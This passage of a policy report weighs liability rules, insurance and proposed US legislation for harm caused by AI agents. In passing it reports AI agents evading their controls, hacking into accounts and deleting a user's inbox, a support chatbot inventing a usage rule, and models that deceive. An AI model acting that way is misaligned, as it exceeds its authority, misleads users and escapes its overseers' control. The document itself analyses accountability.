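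The rules also differ in how much they encourage research into unknown risks, a difference Shavell analysed in 1992. Suppose a $1 million study has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that would otherwise cause an expected $30 million of harm and that costs $1 million to fix. After paying for the fix, the study saves $2.9 million on average, so it is worth doing. A strictly liable developer would do it, because it pays for the harm whether or not it knew about the flaw. Under negligence, a developer that had no reason to know about the flaw pays nothing for the harm, so the study would only add to its costs.

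A court can restore the incentive to investigate by asking what a reasonable developer would have found out. But judges would then have to decide which research was worth doing, which researchers disagree about for advanced AI models. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for a new model's unexplored behaviour than for an ordinary omission such as a missing confirmation step.

### Harms larger than the company

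Neither rule works well when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. A 0.1% chance of a $10 billion disaster is an expected loss of $10 million. But a company worth $2 billion can lose only $2 billion, so its own expected loss is $2 million. A $5 million precaution that removes the risk would benefit society more than it costs, but the company has no financial reason to buy it.

The largest AI developers could pay $10 billion in damages, but not the hundreds of billions or more that could result from a disaster such as an engineered pandemic. Start-ups could pay far less, and so could most people who modify a model that someone else has released for free. A large company can also put risky work in a subsidiary with few assets.

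Gabriel Weil proposes, in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), collecting some of the damages before a disaster happens. Many disasters would resemble smaller incidents. If an AI agent evades its controls and does modest damage, a court can award compensation and add punitive damages for the much larger harm that the same weakness might have caused.

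Suppose the weakness behind the $10 billion risk is 20 times more likely to cause a $1 million accident first, and that the smaller accident has a 2% chance of happening. The firm ignores $8 million of the expected loss from the larger risk because it could never pay it. A $400 million punitive award for the smaller accident would add that $8 million back to the firm's expected liability, making the $5 million precaution worth buying.

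Weil would allow such awards even if no human acted maliciously or recklessly, which would be a large change. The size of the award in this example, 400 times the compensation, is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. Weil has some support in *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), where the Court upheld an award 526 times the actual loss, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more damage. But the potential victim in *TXO* was the party that won the award, whereas a catastrophe would mostly injure people who are not part of the case. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the Court barred juries from using punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming such people.

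The proposal also works only if the smaller accident happens first and a jury can estimate the risk of the larger one. Nobody knows how to reliably estimate a chance of catastrophe as small as 0.1%, although a rough estimate would still be better than the zero that courts implicitly use now.

Weil also supports compulsory insurance. If the firm in the example had to carry $10 billion of cover, an insurer that thought the risk was 0.1% would charge at least $10 million. The firm would take the precaution if doing so cut the premium by more than $5 million. The closest US model is the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which requires each nuclear plant operator to buy private insurance, now about $500 million, and to contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident. The Act caps the industry's liability at the total, roughly $16 billion. Compulsory insurance makes firms safer only if the insurer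 can tell a safe firm from a dangerous one, because charging both the same premium removes whatever incentive they had to be safe.

### Objections to relying on liability

Republican senators worry most about slowing the industry down. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026) quotes Joni Ernst of Iowa as saying that the United States must not fall behind China. The economic argument is that developers receive only part of the benefit of a new product, so they might release too little if they had to pay for all the harm. Small aircraft are the usual example. American manufacturers shipped almost 18,000 in 1978 and fewer than 1,000 in 1994. They blamed lawsuits for much of the fall, though a recession and a large stock of used aircraft also hurt them. The objection is weaker where the harm falls on strangers. The rival whose account the shop's AI agent entered, for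 example, got none of the benefit.

The rules for proving causation have a large effect on developers' incentives. Suppose an AI model raises the number of successful attacks on hospitals from 60 a year to 100. Each hospital has to show that its own attack would probably not have happened without the model, but there is a 60% chance that it would have happened anyway. All 100 hospitals could lose, and the developer would pay nothing for the 40 extra attacks.

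With open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, the company best able to make the model safe loses control of it at release. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an AI agent on such a model, hosts it in the cloud, and the agent harms another company. The business may have no money, and the developer may be abroad. Holding the developer liable for harm from every modification would probably end open release in the United States and do some harm to competition and security research. But if developers were never liable for modifications, they would be rewarded for releasing models whose safeguards others can easily remove. A middle course would be to hold the developer liable for modifications it could easily foresee, judged by what its model could do with the safeguards removed.

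The hardest objection to answer is that liability discourages companies from disclosing what their agents did. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators to take the published reports on the July attack and replace "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". He said the result would read like an indictment containing "the defendant's own confession of guilt", according to *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026). California has already built part of its case on what OpenAI admitted, so a company's lawyers could easily conclude that its next report should disclose less.

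Federal evidence rules offer developers limited protection. Claimants generally cannot use a later repair to prove that the earlier version was defective or that the company was careless, but they can use the company's internal tests. Aviation rules go further, since pilots who promptly report their own unintentional mistakes to a NASA system can usually avoid a fine or suspension. A similar system for AI incidents could remove the penalty for reporting while preserving victims' right to compensation.

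However, companies also have some reason to document their risk controls. Monroy's *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* advises them to do so because jurors may treat unexpected behaviour by an AI system as foreseeable evidence of weak safeguards. A company with no records would have little to show them.

### What developers changed, and why

Some AI companies have changed their products soon after being sued. Character.AI announced new protections for young users in October 2024, when Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, and a separate model for teenagers that December, days after two Texas families sued. OpenAI promised parental controls at about the time Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025 and released them a month later.

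The timing suggests that the lawsuits mattered, but they were not the only pressure. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from both companies about how their chatbots affect children. Character.AI's biggest change, ending open-ended chats for under-18s, came in late October 2025, one day after senators introduced the GUARD Act. The bill would ban AI companions for minors and impose criminal penalties on some chatbot companies, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously in April 2026, according to *Senator Hawley's GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from his office. Character.AI also mentioned news reports and questions from regulators.

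Companies also fix products when nobody has sued. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025), a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes several cases. In December 2021 an Amazon Alexa speaker suggested that a child touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted charger. Amazon quickly blocked similar answers after the story reached the news. In December 2023 people got a Chevrolet dealer's chatbot to agree to sell a $70,000 vehicle for $1, and the chatbot soon went offline. In April 2025 a support chatbot for the coding tool Cursor made up a rule against using more than one device, and customers cancelled their subscriptions. The chief executive apologised, refunded customers and promised to label AI-written replies.

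In these cases publicity had an effect within days, while a lawsuit can take years. Publicity works best when the mistake is embarrassing and easy to understand and when customers are harmed. It would do much less for the shopkeeper's supplier, who may never learn that the discount was based on a lie.

Regulation can be just as quick. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen Autopilot's checks on driver attention, after the federal road safety regulator investigated. The *Benavides* jury did not reach its verdict until August 2025. Tesla had faced earlier suits over Autopilot, so liability may have contributed to the recall, but the investigation is the more obvious cause.

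Liability may also lead to changes that make nobody safer, such as routing an AI agent's requests through the customer's computer to reduce the developer's exposure under hacking law.

Ryan Calo told Axios that negligence law can still push companies towards stronger testing and controls, as it has in computer security. That seems reasonable. To confirm it for AI, researchers would need to compare developers who face similar public pressure but different liability rules, and so far there is too little variation to do that.

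### Contracts that move the loss

Developers can also respond to liability by shifting it to customers. OpenAI's standard consumer terms in 2025 capped its liability to a customer at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months. A shopkeeper on a $20-a-month plan with those terms could recover at most $240 for an AI agent's $15,000 overspend. Business customers also had to reimburse OpenAI if someone else sued it over their use of the service.

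The limit does not bind the rival or the supplier, but the reimbursement clause lets the developer pass losses from their claims on to the customer. If the rival won $60,000 from the developer, the developer could demand it from the shop. If the shop had only $10,000, the developer would still lose $50,000, but a customer with enough money would bear the whole loss.

The contract clause shifts losses from the company that can retrain the model to a customer that can only change its settings. In theory, this need not make AI agents less safe, because customers who bear the risk would pay more for a safer product. But a shopkeeper cannot judge how often a model gives false answers and has no power to negotiate.

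Larger customers have obtained better terms. In September 2023 Microsoft promised to defend commercial customers sued for copyright infringement over the output of its Copilot products, as long as they had used the built-in filters. Other developers made similar promises. Microsoft accepted a risk that it understood better than its customers did, and gave them a reason to leave the filters on. A developer could offer the same bargain for an agent's unauthorised purchases, paying for any order above the spending limit if the customer had kept the confirmation step.

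The AI LEAD Act would shift more of the loss to developers. According to National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025), a deployer could ask a court to dismiss it from a suit if the developer was available and solvent. A victim could still pursue the deployer if the developer had gone bankrupt.

### What insurers will cover

Insurers could do some of the checking that small customers can't, but many are trying to avoid the risk. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI-related liabilities. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

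An insurance exclusion for AI agents makes a business more careful with them, because the business would pay for their mistakes itself. The exclusion also leaves victims depending on whatever money the business has.

In *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, Li, an actuary at the insurer Amerisure, explains why insurers hesitate. Coverage is hard to price, Li writes, because AI agents leave thin records and may not behave the same way twice. For example, the open-source agent OpenClaw deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a safety director at Meta, and left no simple way to reconstruct why. It is also hard to work out which policy applies. An agent that leaks a company's passwords raises a cyber claim, while one that sends a binding settlement offer to the wrong person raises a claim for professional error.

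A few firms now sell insurance specifically for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla launched a policy through the Lloyd's of London market in April 2025. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which appeared in July 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with a safety standard and audits. This combination is the most likely to affect developers' behaviour, because a developer that fails the audit pays more or gets no cover. However, the policies are new and much too small to cover a catastrophe, and insurers have few past claims to check whether the audits predict losses.

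### Evidence from cars, aircraft and medicine

Decades of research on liability in older industries have produced mixed results. John Graham, who reviewed car safety for a 1991 Brookings Institution book, found little evidence that major improvements depended on the growth of product liability. Regulation and consumer demand explained more. He thought lawsuits often had their effect through bad publicity, which hurt sales more than the damages hurt profits.

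Liability seems to affect drivers somewhat more clearly. Starting in the 1970s, several US states adopted no-fault insurance, under which injured people claim from their own insurer and can sue the other driver only in serious cases. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia estimated in 2004 that this increased traffic deaths by about 6%. They also found that compulsory insurance led the drivers it covered to take less care. David Loughran's 2001 study for the research institute RAND had found that no-fault laws had no effect on accidents, so the estimate is far from certain.

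In 1994, after small aircraft sales collapsed, Congress barred most suits against the makers of small aircraft more than 18 years old, which created the best natural experiment in aviation. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft on either side of the age limit and found that the end of the makers' liability was associated with a fall of about 13.6% in the probability of an accident. They attribute the fall to owners and pilots flying and maintaining their aircraft more carefully because they could no longer expect compensation from the manufacturer.

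This finding is a reason not to make developers pay for every loss. A shopkeeper who knew the developer would cover any overspending might not bother to set a limit. The finding applies less to the rival and the supplier, who had no control over the AI agent. It may be best to make developers more liable to outsiders like these than to their own customers.

In medicine, Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber compared active-duty soldiers, who cannot sue over treatment in US military hospitals, with other patients there, who can. Doctors spent about 5% less on inpatients who could not sue, and those patients did no worse, so some of the extra care that liability produces seems to be wasted. Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black, however, found that patient safety generally got worse in states that had capped malpractice damages.

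Anaesthesia is a more hopeful example. In the early 1980s American anaesthetists paid some of the highest malpractice premiums in medicine, and a 1982 television programme alarmed the public about deaths under anaesthesia. In 1985 their professional society began studying insurers' files on past claims. Many of the worst injuries came from breathing problems that better monitoring could have caught. The society adopted monitoring standards in 1986, and injuries and premiums both fell. Liability gave anaesthetists a reason to improve and data on past injuries, but it helped that they could see what was going wrong and already had instruments to detect it. Developers of AI agents can detect a missing spending limit, but they can't yet reliably detect a model's tendency to deceive.

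### The choices before Congress

*Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the Trump administration was relying on lawsuits rather than new rules to keep AI safe. It cites experts who say US law may not cover AI agents that go out of control, and *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports the same doubt from a discussion held that month. Lawsuits can keep AI safe only to the extent that victims have claims they can bring.

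Senators from both parties want to strengthen those claims. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, summarised his view as "if you break it, you pay for it" (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). The next day he and Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act, which would make operators and developers of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that supporters defended the idea as an incentive for companies to prevent attacks.

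Hawley's slogan describes strict liability, but the bill is based on fault. Roll Call reports that he planned to make companies liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment. *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese account, describes a lower test for developers, who would be liable if they lacked reasonable safeguards and knew or should have known that their AI agent could hack. Operators would be liable if they knew that the agent would recklessly cause damage.

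Under this version, the argument over developers would be almost entirely about safeguards, since any company that tests its models for hacking skills knows the models have them. This version would also close the gap over intention in the federal hacking statute. Leonard Bailey, who used to head the Justice Department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge over these incidents under the current statute.

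But "should have known" is a negligence standard, and Murphy has said that executives could go to prison. Prison can deter managers whose company could never pay for a disaster, but it is also the penalty most likely to make them keep quiet about incidents. Requiring recklessness for criminal charges, but only negligence for compensation, would reduce that danger.

Ohm encouraged Congress to go further and adopt strict liability for developers, which would give them a reason to look for unknown risks. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft CLAIM Act on 7 October that would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). In the safeguard example, if such a law raised the developer's chance of paying from 30% to above 53%, the developer would buy the safeguard without a regulator requiring it.

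Other proposals would protect developers. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming introduced in June 2025, would shield them from civil suits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products. In return, developers would have to publish how they built and tested the model and its limits. The shield would not cover recklessness. Haykel calls this kind of exchange a "carrot" and contrasts it with schemes that compensate victims regardless of fault.

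In 1986, after lawsuits had driven manufacturers out of the market, Congress shielded makers of childhood vaccines from most injury suits. A tax on each dose compensates the injured instead. This system works partly because a federal agency must first approve each vaccine. AI agents need no such approval, so a similar shield would remove one of the few existing pressures on developers to make them safe.

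A federal preemption clause, which makes federal law override state law, can also shield developers from liability. Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released a draft Great American AI Act in June 2026 that combines transparency and audit rules with preemption, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Most claims that victims of AI agents can bring arise under state tort law, so the effect of such a clause depends largely on whether it overrides only state AI regulations or also blocks ordinary lawsuits. Senator Marsha Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a draft from March, would instead remove a shield by repealing Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what other people post. The repeal would take effect two years after enactment, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability*.

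Companies that violate the AI Kill Switch Act could face penalties of up to $20 million a day, according to Rep. Lieu's office. A regulator could impose them without waiting for a lawsuit or for an AI agent to hurt someone, so it would not need to find a victim, prove causation or estimate the size of a catastrophe. A company worth $2 billion could pay the maximum penalty for 100 days, but it could cover only a fifth of a $10 billion disaster.
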